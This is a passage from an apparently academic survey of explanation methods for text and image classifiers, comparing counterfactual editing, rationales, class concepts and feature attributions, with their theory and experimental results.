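MiCE keeps the mask small with a binary search between 0% and 55% of the text. For example, it might start by masking 27.5% of the words, then try about 14% if the edited text reaches the target class or 41% if it doesn't. If no version reaches the target class, MiCE keeps the three most promising ones and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

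The edit depends on the target prediction. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" has the answer "the drawer". Removing "not" would change the answer to "on the bed", and replacing "clean" with "dirty" would change it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit therefore also answers a contrastive question, such as why the answer is "the drawer" rather than "on the bed".

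MiCE was tested on film reviews (IMDB), posts on six topics (Newsgroups) and multiple-choice reading questions (RACE). The target prediction was always the classifier's second most likely answer.

| Dataset | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

The size of a change is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text. Fluency compares how well a language model predicts the words of the edited and original texts. A score of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

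Flip rate alone is a poor guide to edit quality. Without the editor's extra training, MiCE still changed 99.5% of the film-review predictions, but the edits more than doubled in size, to 36% of the text. Masking random words instead of influential ones during training gave edits of 25.7%. The target label was just as important. When the editor received no label during training, editing or both, the edits covered 32.7% to 36.9%.

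Even the best version doesn't guarantee the smallest edit. In a 230-word review, a 17.3% edit changes about 40 words, and a much shorter one might have worked. The binary search assumes that if a mask is large enough to change the prediction, any larger one is too, but the editor's output is partly random. A user could test an edit by restoring the original words one at a time and checking whether the new prediction survives. This would add time to an already slow method, since MiCE takes about 15 seconds per film review.

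### Changing the prediction, changing little and sounding natural

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five other methods on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacements from the whole vocabulary. CLOSS also uses gradients, but a language model first narrows the choice to words that fit the context. Polyjuice is a small language model trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. FIZLE instructs GPT-4-Turbo to write a counterfactual, and its "guided" version has the model identify the important words first.

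| Method | SST-2: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

Similarity is 1 for an unchanged text, and lower perplexity, measured with a language model, indicates more natural text. CLOSS changed the prediction most often on both datasets, but its sentences were less natural than those of Polyjuice and FIZLE. On film reviews, Polyjuice wrote the most natural sentences, partly because it rewrote so much of the originals, but only about a third of its sentences changed the prediction.

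FIZLE did well on film reviews and badly on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that you can't always tell which words matter to a classifier without its gradients. Almost any reader knows that "hated" reverses "liked", so GPT-4-Turbo can guess what will change a sentiment prediction. It is harder to guess what a particular classifier uses to match questions with answers. The guided version's similarity of 0.85 on QNLI is less impressive because about three quarters of its edits explained nothing.

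The comparison is from 2024, and newer language models may write better edits. Researchers have also moved from single attempts to refining a counterfactual over repeated rounds of feedback, as *iFlip* (2026) does. *iFlip* measures similarity to the original text with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of counting changed words. A paraphrase that replaces every word might therefore count as a small change, so *iFlip*'s similarity scores can't be compared with MiCE's edit sizes.

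None of these measures can replace human judgement. For the master's thesis *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek (2024) asked fluent English speakers and central bank staff to rate edited sentences from the US Federal Reserve's communications on monetary policy. Both groups preferred methods that made minimal changes. The size of an edit was closely related to its fluency rating, but most other automatic measures didn't match the ratings of fluency or plausibility. The staff also commented that a sentence with misused technical terms could be less plausible than one with none. A language model's perplexity score might not reflect such a mistake.

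*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) argues more broadly that neither flip rate nor textual similarity measures whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do.

### When the smallest change is a trick

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Algorithms that find adversarial examples can also find counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, which they call a counterfactual by another name.

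The toy film classifier is easy to attack with misspellings. In "A graet story, moivng and often funny", the classifier no longer counts the two misspelled words, so the total falls from 8 to 2 and the output becomes "negative", though any reader would still call the review positive. The example is faithful, because the classifier does depend on spelling, but it doesn't show how the classifier treats praise and criticism.

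A useful counterfactual usually changes something that people can notice and understand. Attacks on image classifiers often change many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the altered picture may lie just outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the new input must come from a *possible* world as well as a close one. In 2017 they thought counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifications until researchers could better describe what makes an image realistic. For text, MiCE's editor helps keep the changed input realistic by filling the gaps with words that fit the context.

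### Advice that a person can follow

For recourse, a change to the input must be actionable as well as plausible, a distinction made in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025). A teacher with an income of $1 million is implausible. A different date of birth is plausible but not actionable, because nobody can change their own.

Mothilal and colleagues let users state which features may change and within what range, for instance that income can't rise above $200,000. Users can also weight each feature by how hard it is to change. Without these weights, the distance measure counts every change of category as 1, even earning a university degree.

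These limits don't prevent impossible combinations. A program that changes features independently might produce a counterfactual in which a person gains a higher degree and becomes younger. Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules. Other researchers, cited by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, measure the effort a person's actions would take instead of the difference between two inputs. One action can change several features. Changing occupation, for example, often changes a person's income too.

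In the loan example, income and savings are linked in the same way. If the applicant saves an eighth of any pay rise, she needs a rise of only 8 instead of 10, because it also adds 1 to her savings, and 48 + 2 × 6 = 60.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal links between features, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. Their argument is convincing when the applicant is looking for errors in her data, because a clerk can mistype her income without affecting her savings, but less convincing for recourse, since her actions can affect several features at once.

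An actionable change may also improve the prediction without improving the person's situation. In another experiment by Wachter and colleagues, a network predicted diabetes, and one explanation was that a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. Bringing her insulin to this level would not necessarily change her actual risk of diabetes because, as the researchers stress, counterfactuals describe what a model has learned, which may not match reality.

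### A good counterfactual depends on the user's aim

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that no single definition of a good counterfactual suits everyone. They distinguish three aims and, for each aim, say which properties every counterfactual must have.

| Aim | Must be plausible | Must be actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Get a better outcome | yes | yes |
| Understand the model | yes | no |
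| Find weaknesses in the model | no | no |

A "no" means the search should not be limited to such changes, although it may still find them. An engineer who allowed only actionable changes would miss any bias based on gender or ethnicity. In one example, a model requires an applicant to have either $10,000 more income, or $1,000 more and a different gender. The second option is useless as advice, but comparing the two reveals a possible bias. Similarly, a security engineer who allowed only plausible inputs would never test what happens when someone leaves a field empty or types nonsense into it.

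The best distance also varies with the purpose. A person seeking a better outcome may want to change few features, but one very large change can be harder to make than several small ones. An engineer testing for a particular bias can penalize changes to all other features, so that the search concentrates on the sensitive one. For security tests, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues recommend using several distances, because a model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a single pixel changes a lot.

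They support their case with examples rather than experiments. The law-school network is a good example, since a change of race is useless as advice to a student but is the most important finding for an auditor. But one person can have more than one aim. If CK had received only actionable changes, she would have had help applying again but would not have seen any sign that her sex or age had counted against her.

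### Many small changes, and advice that doesn't last

Often several changes are about equally small, and the one a program returns may be useless to the person who receives it. It may involve correct data that she can't alter, even though she could have made a different change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several changes.

Mothilal and colleagues built this into the search. Their method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

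(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The yloss term penalizes counterfactuals that miss the target class. It falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, because pushing the score further would make the changes larger than necessary. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original input, and the third rewards them for differing from each other. det(K) is the determinant of K, a table of similarities with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

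For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². In the loan example, "income +10" and "savings +5" are 1 + 2 = 3 apart when the difference in each feature is divided by that feature's spread, so the determinant is 0.94. "Income +10" and "income +9, savings +0.5" are only 0.3 apart, so their determinant is 0.41. For two identical suggestions, it is 0. A larger λ₂ produces more varied suggestions, but the applicant may have to make larger changes to follow them.

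On four datasets about bail, income, credit risk and loans, DiCE produced more diverse sets of counterfactuals than earlier methods. To estimate what a user could learn from them, Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the counterfactuals alone. It predicted the model's behaviour near the original input about as accurately as LIME. Real users may draw different conclusions than the classifier did from the same examples.

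Recent methods add to this basic design. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines closeness, the number of changed features, plausibility and diversity in one objective, whereas DiCE reduces the number of changed features only after the search. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) mentions the average distance between pairs as another way to measure diversity. The choice of measure can affect the result. If a set contains two identical suggestions and one that is very different, the determinant is 0, but the average distance may still be large.

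The advice can also be unstable. If two changes are almost equally small, a slight difference between applicants can switch which one is smallest, so people with nearly identical finances could receive unrelated advice. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) reduces this problem by using diverse sets of changes, since a set that contains both changes stays the same when their order switches. The paper compares the sets generated for an input and a slightly different one, and on most measures its method was more stable than DiCE, which also produces diverse sets.

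A diverse set of changes offers less protection if the bank changes its model. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same, but an applicant may need a year to save another 5,000 pounds. If the bank raises its threshold from 60 to 65 in the meantime, none of the four changes in the loan table will be enough. The bank could base its advice on a higher score, though applicants would then have to do more than the current threshold requires. It could also promise to apply the old threshold to anyone who follows the advice within a certain time.

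## Do the three kinds of explanation agree with one another?

In the toy film review "A great story, moving and often funny", the word "great" is a rationale for the positive prediction, but the prediction stays positive without it. This is possible because a rationale is one set of words that is enough for the prediction, while a counterfactual change has to break every such set.

### Every change must break every rationale

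We can treat the review as four facts: "great", "moving" and "funny" are present, and "dull" is absent. An editor may delete or insert any of these words. A sufficient set is a group of facts that guarantees the output whatever happens to the others. A change set is a group of facts that the editor can alter to get a different output. A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same property.

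| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|
| "great", no "dull" | no "dull" (insert it) |
| "moving", "funny", no "dull" | "great", "moving" (delete both) |
| | "great", "funny" (delete both) |

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Here, the absence of "dull" is in both sufficient sets, so inserting "dull" breaks both. Breaking both without inserting "dull" requires deleting "great" and either "moving" or "funny". Conversely, a sufficient set must include the absence of "dull" to block the insertion, and either "great" or both "moving" and "funny" to block both pairs of deletions.

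A change set must overlap every sufficient set. Otherwise, changing it could leave a sufficient set intact, and the output would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, if a group of facts overlaps every sufficient set, the remaining facts contain no complete sufficient set. They can't guarantee the output, so some alteration of the group must change it. Ignatiev and his co-authors take the underlying result from Raymond Reiter's work on automated diagnosis in the 1980s.

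This gives people a way to check explanations against each other. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. The editor might tell an author that a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas would be enough for acceptance. Or the editor might say that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it matters. Barceló and colleagues present these as alternatives, and they can't both be true of one submission unless cutting the formulas also shortens it to ten pages. Without access to the model, a rejected loan applicant could object in the same way if given a rationale and a counterfactual change that have no feature in common.

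Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a feature belongs to every sufficient set exactly when altering it alone can change the prediction. If changing CK's age alone would have changed her credit assessment, every strictly sufficient rationale for that assessment must include her age.

### When the two appear to disagree

The duality holds only if both explanations are found using the same kinds of edits. In the first section, "great" was a rationale by itself because the test could only remove words. Under that rule, the minimal sufficient sets are "great" and the pair "moving" and "funny", and each minimal change deletes "great" plus one of the other two, so the duality still holds. But if a program finds the rationale by removing words and the counterfactual by inserting them, it may return "great" and "add 'dull'", which have nothing in common.

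Most practical rationales also come with a weaker guarantee. The usual test blanks out all the other words together and runs the model once. The toy classifier labels the review "A great story but dull" negative. It also labels a blank text negative, so even an empty rationale passes the test, although deleting "dull" changes the label to positive. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines both strict and probabilistic versions of both kinds of set. A rationale that preserves the prediction only with high probability can also miss a valid change.

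With more than two classes, the duality covers changes to *any* other class. Suppose the toy classifier used a third label, "mixed", for totals from 0 to 3. Inserting "dull" would bring the review's total to 3 and make it mixed. This explains why the review is positive rather than something else, but not why it is positive rather than negative, because making it negative would also require deleting "great". Ignatiev and colleagues can also compute changes that lead to a chosen class, but their duality theorem doesn't apply to these.

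A change set lists which features to change but not by how much. In the loan example from the previous section, a large enough rise in either income or savings secures approval, so each is a minimal change set and the only sufficient set contains both. The applicant can't learn from these sets that she needs another 10 thousand in income. The minimal change sets also leave out the combination "income +8, savings +1", which was the smallest change by one distance measure but alters more features than necessary.

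### One rationale among many

The complete list of sufficient sets determines the complete list of change sets, but a single set from either list doesn't determine the other list. A reader who knows only that "great" and the absence of "dull" are together sufficient for the prediction can infer that any change that flips it must affect at least one of them. The reader can't tell that deleting "great" flips the prediction only if a second word is deleted too.

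An output can have more than one correct and minimal rationale, and which one the reader gets may depend on the arbitrary order in which the method tests the facts. A simple method starts with all four facts and drops each one in turn if the remaining facts still guarantee the output. If it tests "great" first, it ends with "moving", "funny" and the absence of "dull". If it tests "moving" first, it ends with "great" and the absence of "dull".

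A single decision can have a very large number of rationales. For example, a model might use 20 yes-or-no features and approve anyone with at least ten of them. If an applicant has all 20, any ten form a minimal sufficient set, so the approval has 184,756 rationales.

Ignatiev and colleagues counted the sets for real data with a program that used the duality to find all of them. The models were ensembles of small decision trees, not neural networks.

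| Dataset | Sufficient sets per case | Change sets per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| German (credit risk) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |

In the German credit data, a rationale was on average one of 59 equally valid ones. A bank could choose the one that looks best, perhaps leaving out an embarrassing feature, without saying anything false. It couldn't leave out a feature that belongs to every sufficient set, which is another reason for auditors to test features one at a time.

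Change sets were more numerous than sufficient sets but smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer change sets because shorter explanations are easier to interpret. This is plausible for someone who wants a different decision, but less so for someone like CK, who needs to know all the data that counted against her.

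### The cost of being certain

Checking that a proposed change works takes one run of the model, but checking a strict rationale means ruling out every possible exception. If a rationale keeps 20 words of a 145-word review and each of the other 125 can be present or absent, there are more than 10^37 versions to check. Barceló and colleagues measured this difference with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size.

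| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can altering at most k features change the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does this set of features guarantee the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial problems are manageable because the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" is easy to confirm once someone has found an example, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to confirm once someone has found a counterexample, but finding one can be just as hard. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than both, because the program must search through many candidate sets, and checking a single set is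 itself a coNP-complete problem.

Linear models don't require the search because a program can sort the features by contribution, as in the word-deletion shortcut from the first section. A bank that uses a neural network can easily prove to an applicant that a counterfactual change would have worked, but it may be infeasible to prove that no smaller change exists or that a rationale guarantees the decision.

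These are worst-case results for models with yes-or-no inputs, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they may not reflect how hard a model is to explain in practice. For example, finding every explanation for the tree ensembles above usually took seconds, although the slowest case took more than three minutes. The worst-case results still explain why the methods for neural networks in earlier sections produce good rationales and small edits instead of guaranteed ones.

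Bassan and colleagues find that the smallest sufficient sets of neural networks and decision trees are easier to compute for a whole model than for a single case. A global sufficient set is a group of features whose values determine the output for *every* input. For the toy classifier, it consists of all four scoring words. There is only one minimal global set, whereas a single case can have several minimal sets, so dropping features one at a time finds the global set in any order. For a neural network, this takes about one check per feature by a verification tool, a program that tries to prove a statement about all inputs, though each check can still be slow.

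For linear models, it is harder to find a set of features that explains the decision for every applicant than for one. Sorting the features by contribution works for one applicant, but a set for every applicant must hold for every combination of feature values.

An auditor can use the global set to check whether a model ever uses a person's sex. If sex is outside the set, no counterfactual change to sex alone will alter anyone's result. But the set is not a list of class concepts, because it doesn't show which class a feature supports or group related words into themes.

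### Why one score per word is not enough

One score per word is not always enough to derive both the rationale and the change to the input. It is enough for the toy classifier, where the scores are the weights and the threshold is known, but not for two smaller classifiers that respond only to "moving" and "funny". One outputs 1 ("positive") if *either* word is present, and the other only if *both* are. Both classifiers output 1 for a review that contains both words and 0 for a blank text.

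| Classifier | Score of each word | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | 0.5 | "moving"; "funny" | both words |
| Both words | 0.5 | both words | "moving"; "funny" |

Many scoring methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a baseline, here 1 − 0. The words are interchangeable in both classifiers, so a complete method that treats interchangeable words alike must give each word 0.5 in both cases. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, both do this. But the rationales for one classifier are the changes for the other, so a user who sees only the scores can't tell whether deleting one word would alter the prediction.

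A feature's score can even fail to show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose the baseline applicant earns 20 thousand and the real one earns 40. In one model, the credit score rises by 1 point for each extra thousand. In another, it rises by 2 points per thousand up to 35 and then falls by 2 points per thousand. Going from 20 to 40 thousand adds 20 points in both models, so a complete method gives income a score of 20 in both. Yet earning 45 would add 5 points in the first model and subtract 10 in the second. The same problem arises for each feature in a model that adds up separate functions of many features, if the method is also linear (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores) and gives unused features a score of zero.

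*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, studies limits of this kind. The problem in these examples comes from the model's shape, and it disappears if the model is restricted to linear effects or if the user asks a specific question and runs the model again. For example, deleting "moving" and checking the output distinguishes the two film classifiers, and trying an income of 45 distinguishes the two credit models.

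Scores and change sets overlap in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones and collected the pixels in the 100 smallest change sets for each of 100 images. On average, 40% of these pixels were also among SHAP's top pixels, against roughly 8% expected by chance. For one real "6", SHAP highlighted pixels at the edge and in the middle, but only the change sets showed that altering a single edge pixel could flip the prediction, while the middle pixels had to change in pairs. The edge pixels mattered because the generator sometimes left grey marks there, and the classifier had learned to treat these as a sign of a fake.

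### Advice that must sometimes jump

Fokkema and colleagues state another limit in the title of their paper, *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust*. Here, an explanation is robust if a slight change in the input changes it only slightly. An example with one feature shows the conflict between recourse and robustness.

A lender approves personal loans of up to 10 thousand and business loans of at least 20 thousand, and refuses any amount in between. Applicants can change their request by at most 6 thousand. The explanation is a single number, negative if the applicant should ask for less and positive if she should ask for more. An applicant who requested 13 thousand can reach 10 thousand but not 20 thousand, so her number must be negative. One who requested 17 thousand can reach 20 thousand but not 10 thousand, so her number must be positive. If the number varies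 smoothly with the request, it must be zero somewhere between 13 and 17 thousand. An applicant at that point gets no advice, although she can reach at least one approved amount.

No scoring method can avoid this conflict if it must return one number that varies smoothly and always points to a change that works. Relaxing any of these conditions removes the conflict. The lender could offer both options, "ask for 10" and "ask for 20", like the diverse sets of changes in the previous section. It could also let its advice jump, so that people who asked for 14.9 and 15.1 receive opposite recommendations. The conflict doesn't arise for some models, such as the earlier rule that income plus twice savings must reach 60, where more income helps every refused applicant.

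### From a class concept to a changed prediction

An extractive rationale may suggest what to delete from the input but never what to insert. Class concepts can suggest insertions, such as "dull" in the toy review. Yeh and colleagues suggest posing counterfactual questions about concepts directly, by asking which concepts would have to change to alter the outcome.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, connect the class and the single case in a formula. It applies to image networks that average the activations of all patches before a final linear layer. The contribution of concept i in patch p to the score for class c is

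(w꜀ · sᵢ) × (vₚᵢ − bₚᵢ)

where w꜀ is the network's weight vector for the class and sᵢ is the direction in which the network represents the concept. The number vₚᵢ is the amount of the concept in the patch, and bₚᵢ is the amount in a baseline about which the network is as uncertain as possible. The factor on the left is the same for every picture, so it belongs to the class. The one on the right belongs to this picture. In the toy classifier, with a blank review as the baseline, "great" contributes 4 × 1 = 4 and "dull" contributes −5 × 0 = 0. Inserting "dull" changes that 0 to a 1 and the contribution to −5.

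The formula also counts absences as contributions. For a photograph of a baseball field, the concepts that contributed most included the batter's box, the baseball stadium and the *absence* of a forest road. This resembles the absence of "dull" in the sufficient sets. But the method needs a correction for imperfect training, and the correction reversed the sign of the contribution for several concepts, such as "train" and "sky", so small contributions aren't reliable.

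To try out counterfactual changes, the researchers took a photograph that a scene classifier had correctly labelled "driveway". They edited the activations for the patches that showed a road or a building, removing that concept and then adding another.

| Edit to the activations | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | driveway | 69% |
| Remove road | driveway | 30.5% |
| Remove road, add building | apartment building | 22% |
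| Remove building | driveway | 70.4% |
| Remove building, add airplane | runway | 57% |

Removing the road cut the network's confidence by more than half but, like deleting "great" from the toy review, didn't change the class. The road was therefore evidence for "driveway", but removing it wasn't a counterfactual change. Replacing the road with a building did change the class, although a confidence of 22% suggests that the result was far from certain. The researchers didn't report the effect of adding a building without removing the road, so the combined edit may not be minimal.

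This example uses only one photograph, and the rest of the network classified altered activations, not an edited photograph. Those activations may not correspond to any real picture. The concept names are also approximate. The program found the concepts without labels and named them afterwards by comparing them with an annotated dataset. On average, its detectors recognised only about a fifth of the patches that contained the named concept.

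Adding or removing a concept also requires the right direction. Suppose a network represents "road" by raising two activations equally, while shadows affect only the second. A detector that ignores shadows should use only the first activation. But if a program removes the road by lowering only the first, later layers can still use the information about it in the second. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore learn one direction for detecting each concept and another for changing it. The concept vectors that TCAV obtains from a linear classifier are directions for detecting concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting averages instead, which gives a direction closer to the one needed for changing a concept.

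An experiment with chess pieces tests such edits on many cases. The researchers trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, and printed the word "rook" on half of the rook pictures. The network labelled every watermarked test picture a rook. Suppressing the watermark concept in the activations changed the prediction for 70% of the watermarked bishops and 86% of the knights. Suppressing random directions made no difference to accuracy in nine of ten trials, and suppressing the direction that detects the watermark made no difference either.

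The researchers also had the same test pictures without the watermark, which showed the effect of a real edit to the input. The network recognised 95% of the bishops and 95% of the knights in these clean pictures, but only 50% of the bishops and 72% of the knights when the researchers suppressed the concept instead. Suppressing the concept correctly showed what caused the errors, but it was a poor way to predict the network's output for a particular picture without the watermark.

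## Can one network be trained to give all three?

A bank could run three separate programs on its loan model to get a rationale, a list of class concepts and a counterfactual change. But each program would make its own approximations, and the results might contradict one another. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to train networks that produce more than one kind of explanation along with the prediction. None of the networks below gives all three, and some of their explanations are less related to the prediction than they appear.

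### Rationales pulled towards a class

*RANCC* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2020) describes a text classifier that learns, in one training run, to select words and group its selections by class. The network gives every word in a text a score, turns the scores into probabilities and keeps as many words as the user asks for. It multiplies each kept word's vector by the word's probability and passes the results to an LSTM, a type of network that reads words in order. The LSTM's final state determines the class.

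RANCC also learns one vector for each class, called a concept vector. Training minimises the sum of the usual classification loss and two others:

selection loss = −λ A log p(selected words)

grouping loss = A × (1 − cos(r, c))

Here A is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, r is the average of the selected words' weighted vectors, and c is the concept vector of the predicted class. The selection loss makes the network more likely to keep words that led to a correct prediction. The grouping loss pulls rationales such as "very nice movie" and "enjoyed the movie" towards the same vector.

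Babiker and colleagues cut IMDB film reviews to 50 words and AG News items to 20, so 10% of the text was five words of a review or two words of a news item. With 10% of the words, RANCC classified the reviews about as accurately as an ordinary LSTM that read all 50. On AG News, which has four classes, its accuracy was 86% with 10% of the words and 87% with 40%.

Even two words may be good evidence for choosing among four classes, since a word like "Microsoft" narrows the choice a lot. But the part of the network that selects them reads all 20 words, so it could encode the class in its choice, like the generators that used punctuation as a code. Babiker and colleagues showed that the selected words affect the prediction, but this doesn't rule out a code, because removing a code word would also change the prediction. Removing the top 10% of words from film reviews shifted the predicted probabilities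 by 0.35 (measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means no change), compared with 0.29 when integrated gradients chose the words and 0.25 when LIME did.

The concepts are more disappointing, because RANCC assumes exactly one per class. Its concept for positive reviews is "positive sentiment", which just names the class, so an engineer who wanted to know what the network associates with "positive" would learn nothing from it. The lists of frequently selected words are more useful. The list for positive reviews contains "great", "original" and "cool", but also "horror", which suggests that the network may treat a genre as praise. Shi and colleagues' network, which has ten concept units, could at least separate company names from place names within the class "business".

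The concept vectors also play no part in the prediction. RANCC looks one up only after the LSTM has chosen the class, so deleting them all from the trained network would not change its predictions. Babiker and colleagues present plots in which the rationales form neat clusters, but the program adds the class's concept vector to each rationale before plotting it. This shifts every text in a class by the same amount, which helps separate the classes regardless of what the selected words have in common.

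### A class vector that makes the prediction

RANCC has a compressed version in which the class vectors do decide. It averages the vectors of all the words in a text and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction. Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, develop this idea by training such a classifier alongside a larger network. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

L = classification loss + λ₁(1 − cos(x̄, v)) + λ₂(1 − cos(h, v)) − λ₃D

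where x̄ is the average of the word vectors, v is the vector of the predicted class, h is the larger network's last internal state, and D measures how far apart the class vectors are. After training, the larger network is no longer needed.

The small classifier was more accurate than the large network in all 24 comparisons, across six network designs and four datasets. On IMDB reviews, for example, a Transformer was right 77.0% of the time and the small classifier 81.9%. On nurses' notes of calls to a Canadian health line, an LSTM was right 60.1% of the time and the small classifier 71.7%. The small classifier uses an average, which ignores word order, so its advantage over a Transformer is surprising. The large networks were probably weak baselines, since they started from random word vectors, received at most 50 words and were not tuned. The small classifier was about twelve times faster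 than the Transformer but had only 3% fewer parameters, because nearly all the parameters are word vectors.

DISK-CSV explains a prediction by the cosine between each word's vector and the class vector. These cosines don't add up to the classifier's score. If a text has l words with vectors x₁ to xₗ, then

cos(x̄, v) = Σₜ [‖xₜ‖ / (l‖x̄‖)] × cos(xₜ, v)

so a word's actual contribution also depends on the length of its vector, ‖xₜ‖. A word with a high cosine and a very short vector would look important and contribute almost nothing. Multiplying each cosine by the word's length would solve the problem.

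Babiker and colleagues also offer a "semi-counterfactual" explanation, which scores a word for a class that the classifier did *not* predict. They suggest that a user can infer from this score that the prediction would have changed if the word had been absent. This inference is unsafe, as "great" in the toy film review shows. With only two classes, the extra score is also nearly redundant. For example, "good" scored 0.756 for positive reviews and −0.752 for negative ones.

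Yet this classifier could produce real counterfactual changes with hardly any extra work. Let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors of two classes, scaled to length 1. The classifier prefers class 1 to class 2 whenever

Σₜ xₜ · (u₁ − u₂) > 0

Each word adds a fixed amount to this sum, so the ranking shortcut from the first section finds the smallest deletion that changes the prediction to class 2. Suppose "superb" adds 3 in favour of "positive", "tense" adds 1 and "slow" subtracts 2. The review "superb and tense but slow" totals 2, so it is positive. "Superb" is a rationale because deleting any or all of the other words leaves the total above 0. Deleting "superb" is also the smallest counterfactual change, because it brings the total to −1. Sorting the vocabulary by the same amounts gives a list of words for each class.

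All three kinds of explanation then come from one calculation, so they can't contradict each other. The drawback is that "not dull but good" and "not good but dull" always get the same class, because they contain the same words.

### Contrasts and phrases in a full network

Word order can affect the prediction again in the later networks in Babiker's thesis, because the whole network makes the prediction. One is the news classifier from the first section, which gives contrastive explanations. It learns a vector for each class, with extra loss terms that pull a text towards the vector of its predicted class, push it away from the others and keep the class vectors apart. The two scores it subtracts for each word are the word's cosine similarities with the two class vectors.

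To test these scores, Babiker deleted the highest-scoring words from news items until the predicted class changed. For "sci/tech" items with "business" as the alternative, the probability of "business" rose from 0.13 to 0.52. With "sport" as the alternative, its probability rose only from 0.04 to 0.12. With four classes, the predicted class must have a probability of at least 0.25, so most of those deletions must have changed the prediction to a class other than "sport". The deleted words were evidence that distinguishes "sci/tech" from "sport", but deleting them is not a counterfactual change to "sport".

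In some cases, contrastive scores also did little better than ordinary word scores. Babiker measured how much the alternative's probability rose, on average, when between 25% and 45% of the words were missing. For sci/tech items with "business" as the alternative, the rise was 0.058 with contrastive scores and 0.056 with ordinary ones. For world news with the same alternative, the difference was larger, with rises of 0.065 and 0.040.

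Another network in the thesis has no separate class vectors and compares words and phrases with the weights of its own output layer, which ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. Removing its top-scoring words from IMDB reviews lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.643, compared with 0.459 for LIME. Training with the extra loss barely changed accuracy (79.0%, compared with 79.2% without it). When Babiker added the same loss to RoBERTa, a larger pretrained network, accuracy on AG News fell from 90.7% to 89.2%. The comparison still skips everything between the word vectors and the output layer. A word's vector may point towards "positive" even if later layers reverse the word's meaning.

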